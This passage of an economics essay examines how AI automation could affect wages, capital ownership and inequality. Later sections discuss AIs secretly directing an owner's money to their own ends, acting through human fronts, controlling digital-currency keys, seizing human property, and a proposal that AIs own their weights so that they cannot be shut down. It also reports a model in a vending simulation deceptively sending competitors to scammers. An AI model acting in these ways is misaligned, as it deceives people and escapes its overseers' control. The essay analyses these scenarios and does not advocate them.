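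Restrepo accepts that AI caps human pay but argues that the cap need not be close to zero. He compares the AI economy to a large country trading with a small one. Under Ricardo's principle, a large enough country makes both goods instead of specialising, so its costs set the price. AIs would both cook and draw, and people would sell meals at the price an AI charged. But computing power is finite, so using it for one job leaves less for others. If chips were so scarce that an hour of AI time cost $2,000, the human cook could still earn $20.

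Hanson and Restrepo disagree mostly about how expensive AI time will be relative to everything else. In Hanson's model it keeps getting cheaper, while in Restrepo's its price levels off because AI time is the main input to everything else.

### When do wages keep rising?

Wages can also rise because machines are imperfect substitutes for people. Trammell and Korinek show that extra capital cannot lower the average wage in an economy with two inputs, constant returns to scale and diminishing returns to capital. With constant returns, payments to capital and labour use up all of output:

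K × (return on capital) + L × wage = Y.

An additional machine raises output by the return its owner collects. But because of diminishing returns, it also slightly lowers the return on every other machine. Total payments still have to equal output, so the money the owners of those other machines lose goes to workers. The return on capital stays the same only if machines are perfect substitutes for workers, and in that case the wage does not change either.

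Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once investors have equipped the larger workforce. If their skills differ, both groups gain from trade, and the total pay of the existing workers must rise. Pay can still fall in the occupations where the immigrants are strongest, which hurts workers who cannot retrain. So far, AI has not consistently favoured one kind of worker. In studies that Trammell and Korinek cite, it narrowed differences in productivity among programmers, writers and customer service staff, but widened them among debaters and among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

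People may also want humans to provide certain services, however capable machines become. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. In Hanson's model, even a small demand for such services makes falling wages rise again. Suppose these services keep a 5% share of the economy and a person earns $50,000 when machines first become competitive. With Hanson's other figures, pay would fall to about $25,000 over two years as machines took over other jobs. By then everyone would be working in human-only services, and pay would rise with output per person, passing $50,000 again before the fifth year.

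This result assumes that people keep spending the same fraction of a rapidly growing income on services provided by humans. If they wanted only a fixed number of concerts and childminders, that fraction would shrink. The result also assumes that customers have income to spend, most of which would by then have to come from something other than ordinary work.

Discussions of automation often compare workers to horses, which benefited from better carriages before cars replaced them. Trammell and Korinek add that real spending on horses has never approached zero, even though horses do a far smaller share of all tasks than they used to. That spending has risen and fallen with technology and taste, as has spending on sailing boats. In a standard growth model with an ever-increasing variety of products, each product's share of spending shrinks towards zero while the amount spent on it stays the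 same. Labour's share of income could therefore approach zero without wages doing so, and Trammell and Korinek think economic theory cannot predict what old-fashioned human services will be worth.

The caveat is less reassuring about what each worker earns than about the total wage bill. When demand for horses fell, people could breed fewer of them, so steady spending could support the remaining horses well. The number of people who need a wage doesn't fall with demand for their labor in the same way.

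### When do more machines lower wages?

The guarantee for workers holds when an economy gets more capital or better capital of every kind. It may not hold when a technology improves only one use of capital, because investors may then move their money away from the equipment people work with. For example, a builder becomes less productive if her employer sells the crane to pay for robots.

Trammell and Korinek model an economy with two sectors. One uses only robots. In the other, people work with equipment that earns a third of the sector's income. Investors move capital between the sectors until the returns are equal. If robots become four times as productive, the equipment left for each worker falls to an eighth of its previous level and the wage halves. For wages to rise, the productivity of human workers has to grow more than half as fast as the productivity of robots. If robot productivity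 grew by 10% a year, human productivity would have to grow by over 5% a year, more than twice the historical rate in rich countries.

The effect is milder in Trammell and Korinek's other model, in which robots do the same jobs as people and use the same equipment. Wages grow at the rate of general technological progress minus a third of the rate at which robots improve. With general progress of 1% a year and robots whose cost halves every two years, a wage of $50,000 falls to about $17,400 in ten years. Hanson's formula gives $1,560 for the same fall in cost because he holds the interest rate constant. In Trammell and Korinek's model, cheaper robots raise the return on investment, so the yearly cost of financing a robot falls more slowly than its price.

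Scarce land is a second reason for wages to fall. Machines need sites, minerals and energy, so as their number grows, each worker and each machine has less of these to work with. If all technological progress is in machines, Trammell and Korinek's condition for rising wages simplifies to

elasticity of substitution < 1 / (land's share of income).

If land's share of income is 5%, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20, and if the share is 20%, the limit is 5. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, the elasticity is infinite, so wages fall no matter how small land's share is. If progress makes people and machines equally more productive, wages eventually stagnate.

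Restrepo acknowledges that competition for land also weakens his argument about a zone without AI. People who wanted to farm the old way would have to outbid companies that could put solar panels or factories on the same fields. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage. He adds that combined income from wages and land rents would still rise, but that helps only people who own land.

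The next table shows what could happen in ten years to someone who earns $50,000 when machines first become able to replace her.

| Model | Pay after ten years |
|---|---|
| Hanson, steady interest rate | $1,560 |
| Trammell and Korinek, robots share equipment with people | $17,400 |
| Restrepo, all bottleneck work automated | $50,000 |
| Hanson, 5% of the economy for human-only services | about $250,000 |

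None of these figures is a forecast, and the last one depends on ten years of growth above 30%. In all four cases, machines do essentially all ordinary work. The figures differ because of the interest rate, the price of computing power relative to other goods, and how much people will pay to have a human do the work. Nobody can measure these for an economy that does not exist yet.

### What have employers done so far?

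The employment data of 2026 come from a period of partial automation, and in most of these models wages rise during that stage. High wages today would therefore be consistent with a later collapse, and a shortage of jobs for one group would not prove that a collapse was coming. The data are more useful for showing which workers AI competes with first.

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the group with the most such tasks, so there is no sign of widespread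 job losses.

By contrast, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them instead of working with it.

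Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT. National surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected AI as the explanation for the 16% decline reported in an earlier version of the study.

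Other American studies point to a weaker effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's household survey for June to August 2026. Unemployment among new graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but were not looking for one made no difference. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study attributes a rise of 2.9 percentage points in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds between April 2023 and late 2025 to a general lack of vacancies. According to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*, the study attributes a further 1.1 points to employers' shift towards AI-related roles and more specialised skills.

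French data look more like the ADP results. The Banque de France, the country's central bank, and the business school HEC Paris combined official records of hiring and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of firms' use of AI, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*. From November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. Hires on all types of contract fell by 22.1% in exposed occupations and rose by 1% in physical ones, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, so firms did not simply switch to temporary contracts. The gap in permanent hiring between the most and least exposed occupations narrows with age, from 20.8 percentage points for people in their twenties to 3.8 for those over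 50.

However, young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations, so part of the drop in hiring reflects lower turnover rather than fewer jobs. Nearly 600 of the roughly 6,000 firms studied used AI intensively, and their total employment did not fall significantly compared with the others, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The study cannot establish what caused the hiring gap because it measured how intensively firms used AI only in early 2026, long after the gap had opened.

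Statistics Canada found almost the reverse. It used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 to compare the six months before ChatGPT with the latest six months. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs where AI could replace people, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people. But the Bank of Canada finds that since 2019, unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, though part of that period came before generative AI.

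AI's total effect on employment is still unknown, according to the French finance ministry paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. Genre and Parpais report that companies in a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

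Data on pay would test the wage models more directly than data on hiring. If AI could fully replace the people in an occupation, the pay of experienced workers should start to follow the price of AI, just like the pay of beginners. In the ADP data, employers have reduced the number of young people they employ in occupations exposed to AI rather than adjusting base pay, and employment of experienced workers in those occupations shows no comparable fall.

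## Would owning capital protect people?

If wages collapse, people could still live on what they own. In the most reassuring scenario, everyone owns a share of the machine economy, and its growth pays for food, housing and medicine without anyone having to work. In Hanson's model, income per person can rise quickly even as wages collapse, provided people keep a constant fraction of capital, either by owning machines or by lending the money to build them.

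If a woman earns $50,000 in wages and $5,000 from investments when machine workers first become worth building, her wage ten years later is about $1,560, as calculated earlier. But if her share of all capital has not changed, her investments then bring in about $450,000 a year at Hanson's growth rate of 45% a year. Someone who started with the same wage but no investments has only the $1,560.

There is some reason to expect owners to keep what their capital produces. Investors today depend on workers, whom they cannot own. Christiano argues in *Machine Intelligence and Capital* that with human-level machine intelligence, most value would lie in machines, land, natural resources and ideas, and whoever produced these could probably own and control them.

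### What keeps the share constant?

A group's share of capital stays the same only if its capital grows as fast as everyone else's. Its capital grows by the return it earns minus what it spends, so its share can shrink if it earns lower returns or spends more than others.

Suppose that one group starts with 99% of all capital, which grows by 20% a year, while a second group's 1% grows by 30%. Both might earn 30%, with the first group spending a tenth of its capital each year. With continuous compounding, the two groups are equally rich after

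ln(99) / (0.30 − 0.20) ≈ 46 years.

By then the first group is about 9,800 times richer than when it began. After another 46 years it owns 1% of all capital and is 96 million times richer.

Physical limits would probably stop growth long before that, but the shares depend only on the gap between the two growth rates. If the first group's wealth grew at 2% and the second's at 12%, the second would still catch up in 46 years, when the first would be only two and a half times as rich as at the start. If the gap were one percentage point, catching up would take 460 years. The second group could be thrifty billionaires, a government fund, or AI systems that spend nothing on themselves.

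### What machines cannot make more of

A shrinking share does little harm when people want things that machines can produce in any quantity. Land is different because its supply is fixed, so more for one owner leaves less for others. The table continues the example, treating the first group as all of humanity. It assumes that rents stay a constant fraction of total income, so they grow as fast as the economy.

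| | Start | After 46 years | After 92 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's wealth | 1 | 9,800 | 96 million |
| Total wealth | 1 | 19,400 | 9.5 billion |
| Land that people can afford to rent | 100% | 51% | 1% |

People in the last column could have almost any manufactured product and still be unable to pay for a garden.

Rents do not have to rise this way, however. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a third good that stands for everything else and also serves as the raw material for the automated one. If everyone has the same relative taste for the last two, total rent on the fixed good is

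rent = (β/γ) × (M − spending on the automated good),

where M is the economy's total stock of the third good and β/γ is how strongly people want the fixed good compared with the third. If automation halves a product's price and people buy 50% more of it, they spend a quarter less on it and use part of the savings to bid for land. Rents go up. If they buy three times as much, they spend more than before, and rents go down. But land in this model is only something that consumers enjoy. The model leaves out the sites that factories and solar panels need, and demand for those would push rents up.

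Who gets to use the land depends on what people own as well as what they can spend. Once spending on the automated good has settled, a group's share of the fixed good in Song's model is

(1 − δ) × (its share of other purchasing power) + δ × (its share of the fixed good's ownership).

Here δ is the fraction of the remaining spending that goes on the fixed good. Suppose people have 1% of other purchasing power but still own all the land. If δ is 5%, they end up using about 6% of the land, and if δ is 50%, they use about half. They choose to rent out the rest because the offers are so high. Owning land therefore protects people more than holding the same wealth in a shrinking share of everything else, but tenants don't get this protection.

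Owning scarce chips may protect people less. Song shows that the rent on chips can fall almost to zero, even if nobody can make more of them, when better technology gets more output from each chip and buyers already have as much of that output as they want. The rent lasts only if computing capacity remains a hard limit on output.

### The return of Piketty's argument

So far the example has treated humanity as one owner. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask which people would own the machines. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, inequality tends to keep growing until a war or another shock interrupts it.

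Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital and labour were complements, so accumulation by the rich corrected itself. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Once machines can replace workers, accumulation no longer corrects itself and Piketty's argument starts to hold.

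Ownership is already much more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures concentration from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For publicly traded shares they estimate well over 0.9, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

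As wages disappear, the distribution of income comes to resemble the distribution of capital. Even if everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of around 0.95. The highest that any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Home ownership would not help much. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to building robots. Most of a home's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. The land itself accounts for little of the value, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

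Inequality would keep growing after that if the rich also saved more or earned higher returns. Their returns may well be higher, because fast-growing firms now tend to stay private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Large investors can pay experts to examine a private firm's secret technology, which small savers can't afford to do. AI might make such firms easier to value, or make it cheaper to pool small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap in returns would close completely.

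New entrepreneurs and wasteful heirs would also do less to break up old fortunes. Entrepreneurs now take a large part of the gains from growth, but if AI systems owned by existing investors replace them, the investors will keep those gains. Heirs could still squander an inheritance, though trusts can limit how fast they spend it. In the long run, nearly everything would belong to people who started out rich, saved almost all their income, took large risks without risking ruin, and bound their heirs to do the same.

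Poor countries would have trouble catching up with rich ones. For decades they have grown faster by giving underused workers better equipment, but this would no longer help if machines needed no workers. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a high, progressive tax on capital would be almost the only way to contain inequality, and that it would have to be global. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, and one raises its tax. If investors earn 5% a year and send all new investment to the other country, that country will have twice as much capital as the first in about a decade. If they earn 100%, this takes at most a year.

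### Would labour's share really reach zero?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but thinks Trammell and Patel jump to an extreme case. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, capital's share approaches 100% only if investors keep finding it worthwhile to add machines, however many there already are. Savers want a return of perhaps 3% to 5% a year for waiting, plus enough to cover the value their machines lose, which could be 30% a year for AI hardware as better models come out. If the return drops below this total of about 33%, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

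The hurdle could take a long time to matter. With a 5% land share, the return on machines would fall by 11% with every tenfold increase in their number. If the return started at 60% a year, it would reach 33% only after the stock of machines had grown about 150,000-fold. By then wages would be a tiny part of income, unless they had risen enormously too.

Albrecht's objection to the tax is more serious. If savers require a certain after-tax return, a tax on capital leads them to save less until the pre-tax return rises enough to compensate them. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn lower wages. A global agreement would stop owners from moving capital abroad, but they could still consume it instead of investing it.

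A standard growth model shows how large this effect can be. In the model, capital earns a third of income and never wears out, and savers require a 5% return after tax. With a 50% tax on capital income, capital must earn 10% before tax. In the long run, the capital stock shrinks by almost two-thirds and wages fall by 29%. Even if the government gives all the revenue to workers, they end up 12% worse off than without the tax.

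Once wages have nearly vanished, workers have little to lose from a further fall in wages, and a capital tax can raise their incomes a great deal even though it slows growth. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth more than it would today. A heavy capital tax therefore makes more sense the further labour's share of income has fallen, and Albrecht's point is mainly an argument against introducing it early.

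### Does it matter who owns the robots?

Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* questions whether this kind of inequality would be a problem. If robots can do every job, they can also meet everyone's material needs, and people may not care who owns the robots. The essay also argues that Trammell and Patel take a one-sided view of human nature. They expect people to resent others' wealth even when everyone has plenty, but people who care that much about one another would also pay for human company, art and entertainment.

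In notes added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel explain that they use "full automation" to mean that machines can make a close enough substitute for everything people value. People might still have jobs, even very well-paid ones. The disagreement is therefore about how much customers would pay to have a human do the work, and Hanson's 5% example showed that this can make an enormous difference to wages.

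In *Dos Capital*, Zvi points out that falling prices would not save people with neither work nor capital, because they would have no income. But in such a rich economy, a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort. Zvi would happily let other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and ageing had ended. His greater worry about inequality is that wealth buys political power.

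Zvi mainly objects that Trammell and Patel assume people will still own the capital. If AI systems can hold property, the ones that invest best will grow their wealth faster than every human investor, including billionaires. The Gini coefficient would then be a poor guide to how people are doing. In the dual economy of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, for example, inequality among people may eventually decline while the AI systems pull ahead of them. Whether AI systems could hold property, and whether they would respect what people own, are separate questions.

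### Owners who do not understand their companies

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that human owners as a group would fall behind even if they started with all the capital and nobody broke the law. He cites as a precedent the British landowners who lost their lead to industrialists.

Millidge doubts that anyone can buy a small piece of every new industry when an economy is changing quickly, so the landowners probably couldn't have protected themselves this way. Most of the growth comes from new firms, while an index fund holds large, established ones. Even now nobody can invest in every start-up in Silicon Valley. The best new firms may not need outside investors for long, either. Many industrialists borrowed a little to buy one mine or factory and paid for the next out of its profits.

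Investors also find it hard to claim all the gains from businesses they do not understand. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set a rent that took nearly all of the surplus. He could not tell what a cotton mill on the same land would earn, so the mill owner kept much of the profit. Millidge expects people to be in the landlord's position when AI agents set up firms in industries that no human understands. The AIs would keep some of the gains and could reinvest them.

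According to Millidge, people would eventually lose nearly their whole share even if they lost only 1% of the value in each round of growth. That is true in principle, but the speed of the decline depends on how much they lose each time. If AIs keep 1% of people's gains each time the economy doubles, people's share falls by only half a percent per doubling. Halving it would take about 140 doublings, far more than are likely to be physically possible. If AIs keep half the gains, people's share falls by a quarter with each doubling and reaches 1% after 16 doublings, though people would still be more than 600 times richer than at the start. Millidge guesses that established owners have usually captured less than half of the value in past transitions. If so, the faster decline is the relevant one.

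In those transitions, though, the gains went to human founders, who were free to keep them. Trammell and Patel expect such gains to go to investors in future, because investors would own the AI founders. Millidge expects investors to keep missing out on some of the gains, because some AI agents would act independently. He thinks there is little direct economic incentive to build such agents, but that competition could gradually push companies to give AI more autonomy.

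As in the freight scenario, people could also lose control before they lose their shares. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and someone who owns a tiny part of thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. In practice, shareholders can prevent only the worst abuses. AI managers would work faster than human ones, understand more and coordinate more easily with each other.

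In an online discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that most of the old landed class has disappeared and that people notice only the families that did well. Either way, rich heirs are compatible with Millidge's argument, because he expects most people to live better than they do now even as their share approaches zero.

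A better objection from the same discussion is that people would have their own AI systems. If these were completely loyal and as capable as any others, human owners would have no information disadvantage, and loyal managers would run companies as their owners wished. This would answer most of Millidge's argument, but it would not stop people from spending their income, and in the 46-year example spending alone was enough to cost them half of all capital.

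### Could redistribution preserve people's share?

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares proposals for spreading the income from machines. Two work best once AI can do all essential work. Universal basic capital gives everyone a claim on part of the income from capital, and universal basic income gives everyone regular cash paid for by taxing capital. The table lists each proposal's main weakness in an economy that machines run, drawing on the paper and on Trammell and Patel.

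| Policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Fails if people can sell their stakes |
| Capital tax and basic income | Owners can move their capital or lobby for smaller payments |
| Auctioned permits to build robots and chips | A few owners keep the capital, and only its proceeds spread |
| Land and energy taxes | Natural resources earn only about 5% of income |
| Consumption tax | Misses resources that AI uses for purposes other than human consumption |
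| Tax on the use of AI models | Software's share of income shrinks |

The last tax fails because software is easy to copy. The chips and robots that run it are scarce, so in the long run their owners collect nearly all the income.

According to the paper, basic capital has one important advantage over a basic income, which is that its payments rise automatically as the capital grows. A basic income stays useful only if the government keeps raising it. If it were never raised, one that began at 20% of average income would be worth less than 3% after ten years of 20% annual growth, and the owners who paid for it would have strong reason to oppose an increase.

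That advantage is smaller than it looks, because a stake can shrink as a share of the total. Suppose a public fund owns 20% of all capital and pays out enough that its holdings grow at 20% a year, while private owners reinvest everything and their holdings grow at 30%. After twenty years, the fund owns about 3% of all capital. To stay at 20%, it would need to receive 2% of all private capital every year. In the long run, universal basic capital therefore also depends on a tax, although a fairly low one in this example. One proposal in the paper would require large firms to hand over part of their shares, with the amount based on their domestic sales so that they couldn't avoid it by moving abroad.

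Giving everyone an equal share of a single asset can make access to a scarce good less equal. Song considers a population in which the people with the least money own the most land, so everyone can afford the same amount of the scarce good. Dividing the land equally then lets those with more money afford more of the good than others, because they keep their money and gain land.

To narrow the gap in returns, Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest savings deposits more freely and giving fast-growing firms reasons to sell shares to the public. They also suggest requiring people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must, so that the most determined savers' wealth could not outgrow everyone else's. Zvi thinks such a rule would cause colossal waste and that nobody could say what counts as spending.

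All the policy comparisons in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* assume that AI does what people intend and that governments can still collect taxes. Which capital the tax reaches matters just as much. A tax on human investors that funded other people's consumption would reduce total human saving. If AI systems used some capital for their own ends and paid no tax on it, the human share of capital would fall faster than with no redistribution.

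## Could AI systems come to own resources, and would they respect human property?

In most growth models, AI systems are machines owned by people, who spend or invest whatever the machines earn. AI-owned capital is capital whose returns an AI system directs to its own ends, whether or not the AI is the legal owner. For example, a trading program that earns money for a bank has no capital of its own in this sense. It would have some if it secretly spent that money on computing power for a project nobody at the bank had approved, even though the bank would still be the legal owner.

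### What changes when an AI is the customer?

AI ownership would hardly change the growth algebra. In the AK model, the stock of machines grows at the rate sA − d whoever owns them, and AI owners that consumed nothing would only raise the saving rate, s. But economists judge an economy by how well it gives people what they want, and they treat a company's profits as income that some person will eventually enjoy. If AIs built power stations to run calculations useful only to themselves, GDP would still include the power stations, so it could double every year without making people better off.

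Economists also usually take people's preferences as given. Parents can change what a small child wants, sometimes just by explaining something she had not thought of, and the law restricts how other adults may influence her. An AI that understood people far better than they understood it might have similar power over adults. It could acquire land or shares without stealing, by persuading the owners to sell cheaply or to let it manage the property. A voluntary sale is normally good evidence that both sides gain, but not if the buyer can shape what the seller wants.

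Most models assume property is secure. In practice, owning a house or a share means a government or a company keeps a record of it, and courts and police will act on that record. Communist and colonial governments took property from many owners who held valid titles. If AIs came to keep the records, decide the cases and do the policing, human ownership would last only as long as the AIs upheld it.

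A forecast that relies on many such assumptions can fail even if each of them is probably true. If there are ten, each with an independent 60% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 0.6%. Real assumptions are rarely independent, though, and some forecasts need fewer of them. For example, predicting that people will live comfortably on dividends requires an assumption about who owns the machines, but predicting that wages will shrink as a share of income does not.

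### Two economies side by side

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* lists several ways AIs could gain control of what they earn. Managers might hand over control voluntarily, under pressure to raise profits and win market share. The law might recognise AIs as persons, or let them make agreements on behalf of the companies that own them. An AI might also operate through human "puppets", work illegally, or take control by force.

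The paper's equations already had a place for such an owner. In them, people's income from capital before tax is

(1 − ζ) · r · K,

where K is the capital in their country, r is the return on it, and ζ is the share that belongs to foreigners. For the country's residents, an autonomous AI is just like a foreign investor, because they don't receive its profits. Countries can do well out of foreign investment, but largely because foreign-owned factories pay local wages. An AI-owned factory without workers would pay none.

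An AI that controlled its own earnings but only collected fees for its work would not stay rich for long, because software's share of income shrinks towards zero in the long run. To keep more than a negligible share, it would need to buy equipment early. According to the paper, software's share of income could rise sharply for a while before equipment becomes the scarce input.

If AIs buy equipment and respect what people own, the result is the paper's dual economy, in which the AIs' share of capital tends towards one. As the earlier arithmetic of capital shares showed, this happens if AI-owned capital persistently grows even slightly faster than human-owned capital. The paper deliberately leaves saving rates open, but faster growth seems likely if AIs reinvest nearly everything while people live on their dividends.

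The AI economy might trade heavily with people at first. Later, AI-run mines could supply AI-run chip plants, which could supply AI-run data centres, and the fast-growing AI economy would trade less and less with the stagnant human one. The paper takes the idea of a self-contained AI economy from *TASRA* (2023), by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. A human strike or boycott would have little effect on such an economy.

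The two economies would still share a planet, and according to the paper, they could come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. The sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface provides over 5,000 times as much energy as humanity uses. An AI economy that started by using as much energy as humanity and doubled its use every year could use all of that sunlight after about twelve or thirteen years. It would be bidding for farmland well before then. Moving the AI economy into space might avoid the conflict. Otherwise, sufficiently capable AIs might disregard human property altogether, and people's incomes would then be whatever the AIs chose to give them, possibly nothing.

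### How could an AI hold assets today?

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that such a system cannot make an enforceable contract, and that its owner can delete it or take whatever it earns. An AI that wants assets of its own therefore has to act through a person or entity that the law recognises.

The most obvious way for an AI system to control resources is through a company. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires corporate directors to be human. But many states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it, and federal ownership reporting currently exempts companies created in the United States. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software can already control a company through private agreements among the people who set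 it up.

A simpler option is a human front, a person who could register the company, open the bank account and follow the AI's instructions for a fee. But the front would legally own the money and could keep it. The AI could reduce this risk by using several fronts or paying them only as they did the work.

Payment systems for AI agents also make it easier for software to spend money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, lets users sign digital mandates that state what an agent may buy. Coinbase's x402 lets a program pay for online services in digital currency without opening an account with each seller. Neither system makes the agent an owner. But whoever has the secret key to digital currency can move it, so an agent with the only copy of the key would control the funds regardless of who legally owned them.

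*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. An AI manager would receive a secret digital key that let it spend the company's money or settle its lawsuits, and it could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Human owners would have to register publicly, but they would normally risk only what they had invested.

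The A-corp is meant to make someone answerable when an AI causes harm. AIs can copy themselves, work in swarms and vanish, so a victim may be unable to tell which one was responsible. Every action signed with an A-corp's key would count as the company's own, and damages would come out of the money and computing power that its AIs need. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would deter even AIs that do not care about the law.

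The same design could also create a lot of AI-owned capital. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to converge on those of its senior AI managers, because managers would share control only with AIs that shared their goals, and companies that chose badly would run out of money. Like the freight company's shareholders, the human owners would have a legal claim on a business whose decisions they did not make, so a register listing them would show whom to sue but not who controlled the company.

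Other proposals would make AIs owners outright. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested a legal status of "electronic persons" for some robots, mainly to deal with liability. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further and would give an AI inalienable ownership of its own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and of the computing power it needs to exist. People could then never lawfully switch off such an AI by taking back its chips. This would remove a safeguard in the hope that the AI would have less reason to fight.

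### What happened when AIs ran businesses?

In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and answered customers. But employees talked it into discounts, it sold some goods below cost, and the shop lost money. In a later trial with newer models and better tools, the losses mostly stopped, though people could still talk the AI into bad deals.

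Agents have also planned and hosted a live event, which Arbel and colleagues cite as a task in which AIs make countless decisions that no person reviews. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between AI-run vending businesses, agents often ask each other for help. Earlier models tended to help, but when competitors asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recommend good suppliers, it sent them to scammers.

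None of these AIs kept its profits, and people could have stopped any of the trials immediately. The trials therefore provide evidence about the AIs' competence and business ethics, but little evidence about what an AI would do with wealth of its own. The change from giving away discounts to misleading competitors suggests that AIs can get better at business without becoming more honest.

### Would shared law protect people?

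Hanson (2009) argues in *Prefer law to values* that people should care less about robots' values than about whether the robots obey a law that both sides accept. He compares this to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree would look for cheap goods, people she liked and little risk of robbery, not for short, stupid or sickly neighbours. Hanson expects humans to be in a similar position when robots become vastly more capable than people. Humans would have few skills to sell, but even a modest income from their property could buy a comfortable life in such a rich economy.

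Hanson argues that robots who robbed a human would weaken the rules that protect every robot. This holds only if robots use the same law with people as they use among themselves.

A retiree is also an unusually tempting target. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* starts from the idea that a powerful AI would take someone's property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of anything the owner might produce with it. A retiree produces nothing, so by this test the AI would take the property unless stealing it cost at least as much as it was worth.

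In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger Guive thinks that AIs would respect human property for fear that their own would be taken next. Alaska's private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could take it by amending the constitution or winning a war. They don't, mainly because nobody would trust American property rights afterwards. When the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and seized farmers' crops between 1918 and 1921, the economy collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies. AIs with savings of their own would have similar reasons to leave human savings alone, even if no human could do useful work.

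But the AIs could agree on a rule that protects only AIs. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares humans to hens, because nobody who sees a farmer collect eggs concludes that he will rob his neighbours. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted, which people could not do. They would then not need to judge one another by how they treated humans.

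Guive doubts that AIs will coordinate so well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built AI. He also points out that Amazon does not rob people who sell ice cream on the beach, despite being far better organised. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because the ice cream seller relies on courts and police that Amazon does not control. Guive's argument is more persuasive for a period in which many kinds of AI work in the same organisations as people, and no obvious line divides AIs and people into two sides. He accepts that it fails if one AI suddenly surpasses everyone else.

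Powerful states have respected the property of weaker groups in some cases and seized it in others. Britain let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948, but the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee and took their land. Guive thinks this hurt Americans by making other tribes less willing to negotiate, but that harm did not prevent the seizure, and the Cherokee did not get their land back.

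### Is trade worth more than seizure?

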